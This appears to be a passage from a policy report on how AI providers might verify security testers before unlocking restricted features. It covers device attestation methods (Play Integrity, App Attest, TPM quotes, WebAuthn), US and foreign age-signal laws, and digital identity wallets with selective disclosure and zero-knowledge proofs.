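A phone can get several labels at once. It gets none if Google finds signs of an attack or if the app is running in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. The basic label is weaker than its name suggests, because a phone with that label may be acting as a proxy for a virtual copy of Android somewhere else, according to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*.

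On Android 12 and earlier, the strong label requires proof of a sound boot but not a recent update. A phone on these versions can therefore get the strong label even when its last update is too old for a phone on Android 13 or later to qualify. Providers have to check the Android version as well as the label. Germany's interior ministry, the BMI, does this in its guidelines for the country's European identity wallet. The wallet's server must require the strong label on Android 13 or later but can accept the device label on versions 9 to 12.

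Stricter labels exclude more people. When Google added the one-year update rule in May 2025, it estimated that strong results would fall by about 14.5% and the other two labels by about 0.4% each. Many of the excluded phones presumably belong to honest people whose manufacturers have stopped sending updates. Relying on the verdicts also means accepting Google's discretion, because Google can issue a temporary label based on other signals when hardware evidence is unavailable. A provider that requires hardware evidence has to check the certificates itself.

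### Apple's counter

Apple's equivalent, App Attest, focuses on the app and ties the evidence to each request. The app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, Apple's protected hardware, and asks Apple to certify it. According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the server then checks that the certificates lead to Apple's root, that the certificate contains a value derived from the server's own challenge, and that the app's identifier is correct. It then stores the public key with its record of that user and device.

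From then on, the server can require a signed assertion with any request. The app combines the request with a fresh challenge, and the hardware signs both together with a counter that rises each time the app uses the key. If the last counter value the server received was 41, it accepts 42 and rejects another 41. An attacker who intercepts a signed request cannot send it again or change its contents without invalidating the signature.

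Mozilla already protects an AI service in this way. Firefox for iPhone uses App Attest when it contacts the Mozilla server that passes requests to a large language model. According to Mozilla, the app completes a one-time attestation to establish trust, then signs each request. A provider of restricted features could use the same arrangement to reject requests from imitation apps, but Mozilla's use doesn't show how well it would stop a determined attacker who has an approved account.

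App Attest reveals less about the operating system than Android's method does. Apple's *DeviceCheck* states that App Attest cannot definitively identify a device with a compromised operating system. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) announced support for Macs from macOS 27. On Macs, the server can also confirm that the attested key works only while the Mac's full security mode and its protection for system files are both on.

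### Boot records on a PC

A PC often contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements in special registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into such a register. It can only extend the register, which means that the chip combines the old value with the new measurement and hashes the two together:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Suppose a laptop measures its firmware, bootloader and kernel in that order. The final value in the register depends on all three measurements and their order. If someone replaces the bootloader, the register ends with a different value, and later software cannot restore the original value without resetting the machine.

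To attest, the chip signs the register values and the verifier's nonce, producing a message called a quote. The laptop also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log, and if the result matches the signed registers, the log is complete. The verifier can then compare each entry with a list of known software. Because the chip does not measure anything itself, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, it depends on the firmware for correct values, and an attacker who controls the first piece of firmware could supply false ones.

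Someone must also vouch for the quote. According to tpm2-software's *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods* (2019), the manufacturer gives the chip an endorsement key and a certificate. The chip can use these to obtain a separate attestation key, which signs the quotes and can be traced to an approved manufacturer.

Companies already use this evidence to protect their own networks. Microsoft's *Zero Trust and Windows device health* describes sending the registers and the log to a cloud attestation service and using the result to decide whether an employee's laptop may access company systems. A security testing firm that does this could in principle pass the results to an AI provider, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a way to receive them.

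Attestation would not always work for testers, because they often run suspicious code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer they can wipe afterwards. Microsoft's *Windows enrollment attestation* lists several kinds of virtual machine and cloud PC that its device-management service cannot yet attest.

### The model of a security key

OpenAI checks physical security keys through Web Authentication (WebAuthn), the web's login standard. When a user registers a security key, it returns the new passkey's public key and an identifier for the security key's model. It signs this response with a separate attestation key that the manufacturer installed. The server follows the attestation key's certificates to a manufacturer it trusts and looks up the model in a public database. Yubico's *WebAuthn Attestation and Authenticator Metadata* explains that a service can then accept only listed models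 or reject known bad ones.

Attestation identifies the model of a security key but not the individual device. Industry guidance recommends that manufacturers use each attestation certificate in at least 100,000 devices, so the certificate alone does not identify a user. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) also lets a login device sign with the new login key itself, or send no attestation. Both options still work for logging in, but neither proves the model, so a provider that requires a physical security key has to refuse them.

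This attestation happens once, at registration. Later logins prove only that the user still has the same key.

| Method | What it proves | Who signs | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android key attestation | A new key is in secure hardware, and the phone had a given boot state and patch level when it made the key | The phone's secure hardware, certified by Google | Most certified devices that launched with Android 7.0 or later |
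| Play Integrity | Google's assessment of the app, the device and the Play account | Google | Android devices with the Play Store, and Google Play Games on PCs |
| App Attest | A recognised copy of the app, on Apple hardware, sent this request | Apple certifies the key; the Secure Enclave signs each request | iPhones, iPads and other Apple devices, including Macs from macOS 27 |
| TPM quote | Which firmware and system software the PC loaded when it started | The TPM, certified through its manufacturer | PCs with a TPM; support in virtual machines is patchy |
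| WebAuthn attestation | The model of the security key at registration | The security key, certified by its manufacturer | Browsers and apps that support the standard |

### From verdict to decision

Suppose that the freelance tester from the earlier sections uses a provider's Android app to ask for help validating an exploit. The provider's server might receive the following verdict, in Google's format but with invented values and a few fields left out:

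```json
{
  "requestDetails": {
    "requestPackageName": "com.example.aiclient",
    "requestHash": "dmFsaWRhdGUtMDQy",
    "timestampMillis": "1796374800000"
  },
  "appIntegrity": {
    "appRecognitionVerdict": "PLAY_RECOGNIZED",
    "packageName": "com.example.aiclient",
    "versionCode": "118"
  },
  "deviceIntegrity": {
    "deviceRecognitionVerdict": [
      "MEETS_BASIC_INTEGRITY",
      "MEETS_DEVICE_INTEGRITY"
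    ],
    "deviceAttributes": { "sdkVersion": 35 }
  },
  "environmentDetails": {
    "appAccessRiskVerdict": {
      "appsDetected": ["KNOWN_INSTALLED", "UNKNOWN_INSTALLED",
                       "UNKNOWN_CONTROLLING"]
    }
  }
}
```

The server first checks the request details. The hash must match the request that the tester sent, and the timestamp, 9 a.m. UTC on 4 December 2026, must be recent. Otherwise somebody could attach a good verdict to a different request. Google warns that an attacker may be able to fake the app's name in the request details, so the server checks the name again under app integrity, where it belongs to a copy of the app that Google Play recognises.

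The phone has a locked bootloader and an official system, but it lacks the strong label. On Android 15 (number 35 in Google's scheme), that means some part of its software has gone more than a year without a security update. The last line is more worrying because it shows that an app from outside Google Play has permission to control the phone and type into other apps. The app may be a remote-support tool that the tester installed, or it may belong to a thief.

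A provider could sort such verdicts like this:

| Decision | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Strong label, recognised app, no app able to view or control the screen | The request goes on to the usual account and eligibility checks |
| Step up | Device label without the strong one, or an app able to view or control the screen | The user fixes the problem if possible, then confirms with a security key |
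| Refuse | Altered app, mismatched request, or no device label | The restricted feature stays closed on this phone |

The tester's request falls in the middle row. A security key alone would be a poor remedy, because the remote-control app could take over again as soon as the tester logged in. The provider should first ask the tester to close that app, using Google's ready-made prompt, and then request a new verdict. The tester may have no way to get the missing updates, so the provider would have to decide whether a security key makes up for them.

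"Allow" means only that the device check gave no reason to refuse access. The provider would also need a fourth outcome for missing results. A technical fault may prevent Google from evaluating a phone, in which case it makes sense to try again. A tester who has modified a phone for work should still be able to use the restricted feature from another device.

Google itself does not block anyone because of a verdict. Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* lists generating AI content as one moment when an app might run a check, and recommends collecting verdicts for a while before enforcing anything. Google also reports that apps using these features see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. This is weak evidence of how well the checks would work against someone trying to reach a restricted AI feature, because the figure concerns ordinary abuse and compares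 apps whose developers chose to invest in protection with apps whose developers did not.

### What a sound device leaves open

Even a perfect verdict, with every label and no suspicious apps, would not identify the phone's owner. Google's account field records whether the signed-in account obtained the app through Google Play, and does not include a name or profession.

A sound device doesn't show that its user has permission either. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that checks laptops before letting them onto its network. The company wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer, so it needs something specific to the device or its user, such as a public key. Android has an optional feature that attests one such detail, the phone's serial number. The hardware compares the number with a protected copy from the factory, so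 altered system software cannot substitute another. An employer could match the number to its inventory to support a claim that it controls the device, but the provider would still need to know which employee was holding it.

Someone else may still be directing a device that has not been compromised. Google's check for controlling apps covers what is installed and running on the phone, but deliberately excludes accessibility tools that Google has approved. It cannot detect a colleague dictating questions across a desk, or an approved user who sells access and types in strangers' requests. Apple's fraud metric, which estimates how many attested keys a device has produced in 30 days, can help reveal one form of this, in which a compromised device serves many altered copies of an app. It would not flag a person who passes on a few requests a day.

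Attestation can also miss attacks that happen after start-up. A-SIT Plus warns that it cannot detect unknown flaws or exploits that work inside the kernel, because the phone started correctly and its evidence still looks correct. Attackers have also found ways to fake the evidence itself, and the cost of doing so determines how much weight a provider should give to a passed check.

### Tying an identity check to one device

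Attestation is most useful for KYC when it protects the result of an earlier identity check. A passport scan establishes who the tester was on the day of the scan. To use that result months later, the provider needs evidence that the same person is back, and a key that cannot leave the tester's phone is good evidence.

The provider would combine the two checks at enrolment. The tester scans the passport and takes the selfie in the provider's app. In the same session, the server sends a challenge, and the phone makes a key in its secure hardware that works only after a fingerprint. The server checks the certificate chain and the fields, then stores the public key with the identity record. Each time the tester opens the restricted feature, the server sends a new challenge, the tester touches the sensor, and the phone signs the challenge. A valid signature shows that the phone from the identity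 check is present and that somebody able to unlock the key approved the request. A criminal who has only the tester's password or a copy of the passport cannot produce that signature.

Some identity documents already use this kind of proof. Google's *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* describes how the issuer of a mobile driving licence can demand proof that the licence's key is in secure hardware and cannot be exported or cloned. The issuer checks that the challenge matches the one it sent and that no certificates have been revoked. It can also require a screen-lock code or fingerprint for each use, but Google's format does not require this by default, so an issuer that overlooks the setting gets a licence tied to the phone but not to the person who can unlock it.

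The most valuable field for this purpose is the one that shows where the key is stored. The boot state matters because malware that controls the operating system may still be able to use the key through the secure hardware, even though it can't copy it. Requiring a fingerprint for every signature limits this, although a false prompt could persuade the tester to approve the wrong thing. Android has an optional setting for that problem, which allows the key to sign only data that the user has confirmed.

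OpenAI achieves much the same binding by requiring a physical security key before the identity check can begin. For a tester who works on a laptop, that may be as good as an attested phone, because the phone's evidence covers only the phone and the requests would still come from an unexamined laptop. But a phone app can sign each request as well as each login, so a stolen session is of little use on another machine.

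Either way, the link is only as secure as the step in which the provider creates it. If the provider registers the key a week after the passport check, a thief who has the tester's password can register a different phone first. That phone would be genuine, up to date and properly attested. Apple recommends checking that a key does not already belong to another user, which prevents one phone's key from being used for two accounts but would not catch this thief.

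The same gap reopens when a phone is lost or replaced. People change phones every few years, and because the old phone will not export its key, the new one needs its own. If a password and a text message are enough to enrol the replacement, an attacker can report the old phone lost and bypass the secure hardware. While the tester still has both phones, the provider can have them approve the new one from the old one. Once the old phone is gone, the safest course is to repeat the identity check before accepting a new key.

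## How operating systems pass on a user's age

An operating system can send an app facts about the device's user as well as evidence about the device. The main fact lawmakers have so far required it to send is the user's age, so age laws are the one large trial of this kind of signal. California's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Earlier age laws left each website or app to check its own users, much as Anthropic and OpenAI check theirs. *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide from the law firm Kelley Drye, links the move away from that model to its data security risks, citing a breach at the chat service Discord. If the phone already holds the user's age, fewer companies need to collect identity documents.

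### An age typed in at set-up

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which began as bill AB 1043, became law in October 2025. The legislature amended it in September 2026, before it had taken effect, through a second bill whose text GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces. As amended, the Act works like this:

1. An adult sets up an account on a new phone or computer. The operating system must ask for the birth date or age of the device's primary user, who may be the adult or a child.
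2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When someone downloads an app and launches it, the developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store.
4. The operating system replies through a real-time interface and sends only the minimum information that the Act requires.
5. The developer uses the bracket to comply with whatever laws protect users of that age.

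The Act does not require anyone to check the answer in step 1. It does not call for a document or a face scan, so a parent can enter a false birth date, and the operating system accepts whatever age an adult enters for themselves.

The duty applies to operating system providers, defined as anyone who develops, licenses or controls the operating system on a computer, mobile device or other general-purpose computing device. The 2026 amendment exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Without this exemption, the definition would include the volunteers who maintain free systems such as Linux. The duty also applies only to systems with an account set-up feature. A security tester's Linux laptop may therefore send no age signal and still be lawful.

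The Act's strongest provision treats a developer who receives the signal as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal. This matters because some child protection rules apply only once a company knows that a user is a child, which gives the company a reason not to ask. The developer is also treated as knowing the age range on its website when the user logs in there from the same device.

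If a developer's own records contain clear and convincing information that a user's age is different from the one the signal indicates, the developer must use that information instead. For example, if the signal puts a user at 18 or over but a parent has told the developer that the account belongs to a 12-year-old, the developer must treat the user as 12.

California's attorney general enforces the Act and can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $7,500 for each intentional one. Operating systems on devices set up before 2027 must offer the age question before 1 July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI both have apps in the main stores, so they will soon receive a platform signal about their users, though only about age.

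### One request on an iPhone and one on Android

Apple and Google built interfaces of this kind before California's deadline. Apple introduced its Declared Age Range interface in 2025. A parent might set up an iPhone for a 14-year-old, who then opens a chat app from an AI company that applies different rules at 13, 16 and 18.

The app sends those three ages to the iPhone. Depending on the family's settings, the phone asks whether to share an age range or follows a choice the parent has already made. If the answer is yes, the app receives the range 13 to 15 and a label showing where the age came from, in this case a guardian's declaration. It does not receive the birth date. If the answer is no, the app learns only that the user declined, and the company has to decide how to treat a user whose age it doesn't know.

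Google's equivalent, Play Age Signals, comes from the Google Play store, not from Android itself, so a phone without the store cannot supply it. An app receives a status for the user and, for a child's account, an age range. Google designed the interface for places whose laws call for it, and an app may get an empty reply about a user elsewhere.

How far a developer can trust the value depends on what lies behind it:

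| Basis of the age | Apple's label | Google's status | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user typed it | Self-declared | No equivalent to "verified" | Weak, because anyone can type an earlier year |
| A parent set it on a child's account | Guardian-declared | Supervised | As good as the parent's honesty and attention |
| Somebody checked a payment card or identity document | Separate labels for each method | Verified, which can also rest on an estimate from the user's face | Better, though a card may be borrowed and an estimate can be several years out |
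| Nothing | Sharing declined | Unknown | None |

The *2026 Age Assurance Report* (2026), published by Virginia's legislature, notes that the international standard on age assurance treats an unchecked declaration of age as a weak control. California's law still relies on such declarations. It requires the operating system to send only the user's age bracket, so a developer could receive "18 or over" without learning whether anyone had checked the user's age. Apple's label is more useful here because a developer can demand stronger evidence where a mistake would matter more.

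The reply also arrives inside the app, so a developer would need device attestation to rule out changes made by altered software. Neither interface can detect that a teenager has borrowed an adult's phone.

### Laws that put the app store in charge

Texas, Utah and Louisiana have stricter laws than California. They require app stores to verify ages and to block minors from downloading apps unless a parent agrees, while California does not require parental permission for downloads (MediaPost, *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*). Google and Meta supported the California bill.

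The Texas law, Senate Bill 2420, applies when someone creates an app store account. The store must use a commercially reasonable method to place the user in one of the same four age groups. It must also link a minor's account to a parent's and get the parent's consent before the minor downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. Developers must rate their apps for each age group and notify the store of significant changes, so that the parent can reconsider.

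According to the Virginia report, US app store laws that require stores to "verify" age let a parent or guardian satisfy the check for a minor by attesting to the minor's age. So for many children, the Texas signal may rest on the same kind of statement as California's. The larger difference is that a store in Texas can refuse the download, while a store in California passes the age bracket to the developer, who decides how to respond.

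Texas's law has been in court since October 2025. *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026) describes the early stages of the litigation. A technology trade association and a student group sued, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In December, federal judge Robert Pitman blocked the law shortly before it was due to take effect, comparing it to a law requiring every bookstore to check every customer's age at the door.

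In late May 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, let the state enforce the law while the appeal continued. It gave its reasons on 4 June in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). The judges thought Pitman had probably applied too strict a test. They reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because the user gives personal data in exchange. Courts review rules about commercial speech more leniently, and the judges expected the law to pass that review. They also thought Pitman had gone too far in barring enforcement against everyone, including companies that had not sued.

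On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene, without explanation. Sellers (2026), in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*, reported in August that a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit was hearing the appeal, and that the outcome could depend on how the law classifies app stores. Texas may enforce the law until the panel rules. The June order is therefore a prediction about the result, not a final judgment on the law.

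The judges' reasoning would apply only loosely to AI access. A government rule about who may ask a model certain questions would affect what people can read and write more directly than a rule about downloads, which concerns a sale or something like one, so a court might well apply a stricter test.

Other states are following Texas. *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Louisiana and Utah have amended their laws and that Alabama has passed one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Louisiana and Utah laws had not taken effect as of early July, according to Cobler and Nguyen. A developer with users in several states may soon have to handle ages that different parties determined in different ways.

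Congress has considered a national version, the App Store Accountability Act, which passed a House committee by 26 votes to 23 on 4 March (Fortune, 2026). The draft in the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 3149* (2026) let the Federal Trade Commission and the states enforce it, and included safe harbours, which protect companies that meet set conditions. House negotiators left the bill out of their June package on children's safety. Reed (2026), who leads a trade group for app developers, welcomed the omission and called the bill Meta's proposal.

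The package, the KIDS Act, passed the House by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that it would require parental controls for AI chatbots, among other services. The bill does not explicitly demand age checks, but Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that it could lead to them, because a company that is liable for what it "knows" about teenagers will collect driving licences or face scans to protect itself. California's rule addresses that problem by defining what counts as knowledge.

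A Senate committee unanimously approved a competing bill on 5 August (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*), and the two chambers still had to settle their differences. Any bill that isn't law when this Congress ends in early January must start again. For now, the states decide what an operating system or app store has to do.

### Establishing an age, passing it on and acting on it

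These laws differ mainly in how they divide the work. In *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance*, a July 2026 Georgetown University report, Winecoff and Cooper separate three tasks: assessing the user's age, signalling the result to the app, and enforcing the right protections or restrictions. One company can do all of them, or three companies can each do one.

| Law or proposal | Who assesses the age | Who signals it | Who acts on it |
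|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nobody checks; an adult declares it | Operating system and app store | Developer |
| Texas | App store | App store | App store blocks downloads without consent; developers rate their apps |
| UK and Australia | The online service or a firm it hires | Usually no separate signal | The online service |
| Brazil | Operating system and app store | Operating system and app store | The online service, which also needs its own safeguards |
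| Winecoff and Cooper's proposal | Whichever source the developer chooses | Mobile operating system, on request | Developer, who stays legally responsible |

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 and Australia's 2024 law setting a minimum age for social media both leave the duty to check ages with the service. Brazil's Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents, which took effect in March 2026, is closer to California's law. It requires operating systems and app stores to assess users' ages and offer apps an age signal through a secure interface. Online services must still keep their own safeguards against children seeing unsuitable material, whatever the platform has done.

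Winecoff and Cooper would keep legal responsibility with app developers everywhere. They think a developer should answer for the age information it chooses to use, just as a restaurant is responsible for the food it serves even though suppliers provide it. They also note that an operating system or app store can only allow or block a whole app. A family may want a teenager to be able to message relatives privately but not scroll an endless feed, and only the developer can separate the two.

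This argument applies more strongly to AI, because the same chat app answers a schoolchild's questions and helps approved customers write exploits. An operating system could block the app or let it run, but only the provider sees which requests need the restricted mode.

Other parts of their advice depend on the purpose being children's safety. They would limit operating-system duties to phones, because teenagers encounter most of the harm there and because phones resist tampering better than desktop computers, where users can install software from anywhere and may control the whole operating system. Winecoff and Cooper mention software engineering and enterprise settings as places where alternative operating systems are widespread. Much restricted AI work happens in those settings, so phones, which they consider the most practical devices to cover, are a poor match for security testers.

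They do not expect the signal to stop every child. They judge a system by whether it reduces harm enough to justify its drawbacks for privacy, competition and access. That is a reasonable standard for default settings, where a teenager the signal misses sees what every adult sees. A provider deciding who may use its model to write exploits has less room for error, because a single wrongly approved criminal can attack many people.

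### Who answers for a wrong signal

In California, probably nobody is liable for an honest mistake. An operating system provider or app store that tries in good faith to comply is not liable for an erroneous age signal or for what a developer does with it. A developer that tries in good faith to comply is not liable for an erroneous signal or for the operating system provider's conduct. The Act sets no penalty for an adult who enters the wrong birth year, and it creates no liability when somebody else uses a shared device.

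The Texas law instead protects reliance on an app's age rating. As the Fifth Circuit judges read it, a store may rely in good faith on the developer's rating, and the developer is not liable for a wrong rating if it consistently applied widely adopted industry standards. These protections make the system workable, since few companies would pass on information if every error could bring a lawsuit, but they also remove much of the incentive to find errors.

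Banks faced the same problem earlier, when one firm wanted to use another's customer check. US customer identification rules let a bank rely on another financial institution only if the two share the customer and the reliance is reasonable. The other firm must also have an anti-money-laundering programme and a federal regulator, and sign a contract promising to certify each year that it is running the programme and will carry out the checks. If the bank can show all this, regulators do not hold it responsible when the other firm does the check badly.

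The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards against money laundering, is stricter. It lets countries allow financial institutions to rely on a regulated third party's identity checks, but an institution that does so remains ultimately responsible. The institution must obtain the customer's identity information immediately and be able to get copies of the underlying documents without delay.

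| Arrangement | Who did the original check | What the relying firm must do | Who bears a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California age signal | Nobody needs to have checked | Request the signal and act on better evidence in its own records | Nobody, if everyone acted in good faith |
| US bank reliance | A regulated financial firm | Show that reliance was reasonable, with a contract and yearly certification | The relying bank is excused if it met the conditions |
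| International bank standard | A regulated and supervised third party | Obtain the identity information and have access to the documents | The relying institution |

When Anthropic pays Persona to examine passports, Persona works on Anthropic's behalf. If a bank hired a vendor for such work, banking rules would treat the work as the bank's own. If Anthropic instead accepted a statement that Apple had produced for its own reasons, it would be doing what banking rules call reliance. No comparable rule covers when AI providers may do this.

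The bank model would be a better starting point for restricted AI features than California's. A provider needs to know that somebody carried out the check and kept a record, and that a regulator or a contract would penalize careless checking. The California model is based on the assumption that a false answer mostly affects the household that gave it, but an applicant who makes a false professional claim could use the features to attack other people.

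California's rule about contrary evidence is worth copying, but with a lower threshold. It requires developers to override the age signal once they have clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong. An AI provider that saw signs of misuse could not sensibly wait for that much certainty, and would need to pause access on reasonable suspicion and then let the user explain.

Platform vendors would also have to accept the risk of vouching for users. Apple and Google have accepted a role in age signals under laws that largely shield them from the consequences of errors. They would gain little from vouching for a penetration tester and could face large legal claims if the tester turned out to be a thief. They would presumably refuse, or offer a signal with a disclaimer that left the AI provider little better off.

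### Why a profession is harder to signal than an age

Age is unusually well suited to being passed on by an operating system. Everyone has an age, it changes on a predictable date, and four brackets are enough for most laws. A parent setting up a child's phone knows the child's age and usually wants the phone to have the right settings. An AI provider giving access to a restricted feature needs other facts about a small group of people, and a device's set-up screen is a poor place to collect them.

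| Fact | Who can confirm it | How long it stays true |
|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | The person, a parent or a government | Until a known birthday |
| Profession | A professional register or certificate body | Often years |
| Employer | The employer | Until the person leaves, which can happen any day |
| Authorisation to test a system | The system's owner | For one job, sometimes only a few days |

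Apple could learn a freelance tester's age once and update the age bracket for decades without asking again. Signalling that the tester is authorised would be harder, because Apple would need to know which client had agreed to the test, which servers the agreement covered and when it ended. Apple would also need to be told immediately if the client withdrew permission. The client and the tester know these details, but Apple is not part of their agreement.

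Self-declaration also works less well for profession than for age. Most adults who set up a device gain little by lying about their age, since they are over 18. But nearly everyone who falsely claimed to be a security professional would do so to get the restricted feature, so declarations would be least reliable among the people the provider most wants to stop.

A user's age is little help in deciding who should have access to dangerous capabilities, because many criminals are adults. An age bracket could in principle confirm that an applicant meets OpenAI's minimum age, but OpenAI already checks applicants' passports, and a passport's birth date is stronger evidence than a declared one.

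A provider also could not simply reuse California's channel. The Act forbids anyone to request a signal unless a law requires it, and forbids operating systems and developers to share the signal with third parties for purposes the Act does not require. Winecoff and Cooper recommend such limits because systems built to establish age may gradually come to be used for identity verification, profiling or fraud detection. A signal about security work would need its own legal basis or a voluntary agreement between platform vendors and providers, and should have its own limits on use.

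Some of the design would still carry over. The app could ask a narrow question, such as whether the user holds a recognised testing certificate, and receive a yes or no without the user's name. The reply could include a label like Apple's to show whether the user declared the answer or a certificate body confirmed it. The provider would also need the date of confirmation, because a certificate valid last year may have lapsed.

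A more direct route already exists for employees. Many companies run a central login system that can show an outside service which staff belong to a given team. An AI provider that accepts this login gets the information from the employer, which knows who is currently on the testing team and could lose its own access if it vouched carelessly. For a freelancer, a client, professional register or sponsoring institution would have to vouch instead, and the operating system could at most pass on that confirmation.

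## How a digital identity wallet proves a fact about its holder

A digital identity wallet gives a tester a reliable way to show an AI provider that a certification body has confirmed their qualification, without Apple or Google vouching for them. The certification body (the issuer) signs a credential, and the tester (the holder) keeps it in the wallet. The AI provider (the relying party) receives a proof and decides what to do with it.

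### From identity card to proof

Suppose that the freelance tester lives in Germany and that a provider has agreed to accept d-you, the state wallet due in January 2027. According to the German government's *Frequently asked questions*, the tester would use it like this:

1. The tester reads the chip in their identity card with the phone and enters the card's PIN. An issuer signs the data, and the wallet stores the result. The tester doesn't need the card again.
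2. On the provider's website, the tester clicks a button or scans a QR code, which sends a request to the wallet.
3. The wallet checks that the provider is a registered relying party and that it is asking only for data it registered to request for this purpose.
4. The wallet shows who is asking and for what. The tester approves the request and enters a six-digit PIN.
5. The wallet sends the approved data, encrypted, straight to the provider, which checks the issuer's signature. The issuer takes no part in this step and does not learn where the tester used the credential.

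The signature is what a passport scan lacks. If someone changes one letter in a signed credential, the signature no longer matches.

The registration in step 3 also restrains the provider, which must state publicly what data it intends to request. A provider that registered for names and ages could not quietly add home addresses. This protection is weaker outside Germany's wallet. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that the EU dropped a plan to make every relying party hold a certificate listing the data it may request.

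### Showing one fact at a time

A wallet can reveal one fact from a credential and keep the rest hidden, which is called selective disclosure. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a single issuer vouches for two facts about the tester: that they are over 18 and that they are an accredited penetration tester. For each fact, the issuer picks a long random value called a salt. It then puts the salt, the name of the fact and its value through a hash function, H:

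digest = H(salt, name, value)

With invented and shortened numbers, the result might be:

| Salt | Name | Value | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5d0f… | over_18 | true | 3fa7… |
| e81b… | accredited_penetration_tester | true | 90c4… |

The issuer writes the two digests into a document, leaving out the salts, names and values. It adds an expiry date and a public key from the tester's wallet, then signs the whole document. The wallet receives the signed document and, separately, the salt, name and value for each fact.

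To prove the accreditation, the wallet sends the provider the signed document and one triple: e81b…, accredited_penetration_tester, true. The provider checks the issuer's signature on the document. It then hashes the triple, gets 90c4…, and looks for that digest in the document. A match shows that the issuer signed this value. If the issuer had signed "false" and the tester changed it to "true", the hash would match no digest in the document.

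The provider also receives 3fa7…, the digest for the age. Without a salt, the provider could hash both possible values of "over 18" and see which one matches. With a random 128-bit salt, it would have to try up to 2^128 salts for each value, which no computer can do. It can still count the digests to guess how many facts the credential holds, so some issuers add decoy digests.

An adult website could ask the same wallet for the other triple and learn that the tester is over 18, but nothing about the tester's work.

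In practice, a government would sign the tester's age and a certification body would sign the accreditation, so the tester would hold two credentials. The provider then needs to know that both belong to the same person, because otherwise someone could present their own identity card with a friend's accreditation. The simplest remedy is to reveal the name and birth date from both credentials, which reduces the tester's privacy. Alternatively, the certification body could check the identity credential before issuing its own, and tie the new credential to the same wallet. The provider would then rely on the certification body to do both steps properly.

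### Driving licences in Apple's and Google's wallets

Mobile driving licences use the same method. Under ISO/IEC 18013-5, the international standard for showing a licence in person, the licensing authority signs a list of digests, each made from a random value and a data field's name and contents. The standard includes a field for being over 18, so holders can prove they are over 18 without showing a birth date. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 18013-7, covers showing the licence online, which is what an AI provider would need.

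Some US states let residents keep their driver's licence in Apple Wallet or Google Wallet. The state signs the licence, and Apple or Google supplies the app. Both companies also let people create a digital ID from a US passport by scanning its chip and taking a selfie. Apple or Google signs this ID itself, so a relying party that accepts it depends on that company's identity proofing, much as it would with a platform signal.

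None of these documents includes the holder's profession, but they do include a portrait. A provider could compare it with a live selfie if it wanted evidence that the holder was present as well as the phone. This would again require a camera, but the provider would be comparing the selfie with a picture the issuer had signed.

### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

Selective disclosure hides the other facts in a credential, but providers can still recognize the credential. Its digests, the issuer's signature and the wallet's public key are the same each time the tester shows it, so together they act as a serial number. Two providers could compare them and discover that they had the same customer, even if neither had received a name.

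An issuer can reduce this linkability by giving the wallet a batch of single-use credentials, each with new salts and a new key. Providers then have no repeated values to compare. But the issuer knows which signatures it gave to whom, so a provider and an issuer that combined their records could still identify the tester.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. Instead of sending the credential, the phone proves that all of these things hold at once:

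- it has a document that this issuer signed;
- the document has not expired;
- one of the digests in it equals H(salt, over_18, true), for a salt that the phone knows;
- the key named in the document has just signed the relying party's random challenge.

The relying party never sees the document, the signature, the digests or the key. In one common approach, the phone writes out every arithmetic step of these checks, hides the numbers behind random masks and commits to them. A hash function then selects random tests of whether the hidden steps are consistent. If a phone making a false proof had a 50% chance of passing each test, it would pass 80 independent tests about once in 2^80 attempts. The phone uses new masks for each proof, so even the issuer cannot link two proofs made from the same credential.

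| What the tester shows | Can two providers match their customer? | Could the issuer help a provider identify the tester? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed passport | Yes, by name | Not needed, since the name is visible |
| One fact, same credential every time | Yes, by the signature | Yes |
| One fact, single-use credentials | No | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No |

The table covers only what the credential reveals. If the tester pays by card, the provider has a name whatever the wallet does. The EFF also doubts that services will keep a proof separate from the account data, profiles and interests they already hold. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets* (Barnett, 2026) shows that the EFF still has reservations even though the technology has improved.

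### The EU's age verification app

The European Commission has built an app that uses these techniques to prove a user's age. The user proves their age once to an issuer approved by their country, such as a bank, post office or digital ID provider. They can also scan a passport and record a video selfie, which the app compares on the phone without sending either to a server. The app then stores a proof of age without their name. A website that requests proof receives a yes or no. The issuer does not learn which site made the request, and each proof works only once, according to Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026).

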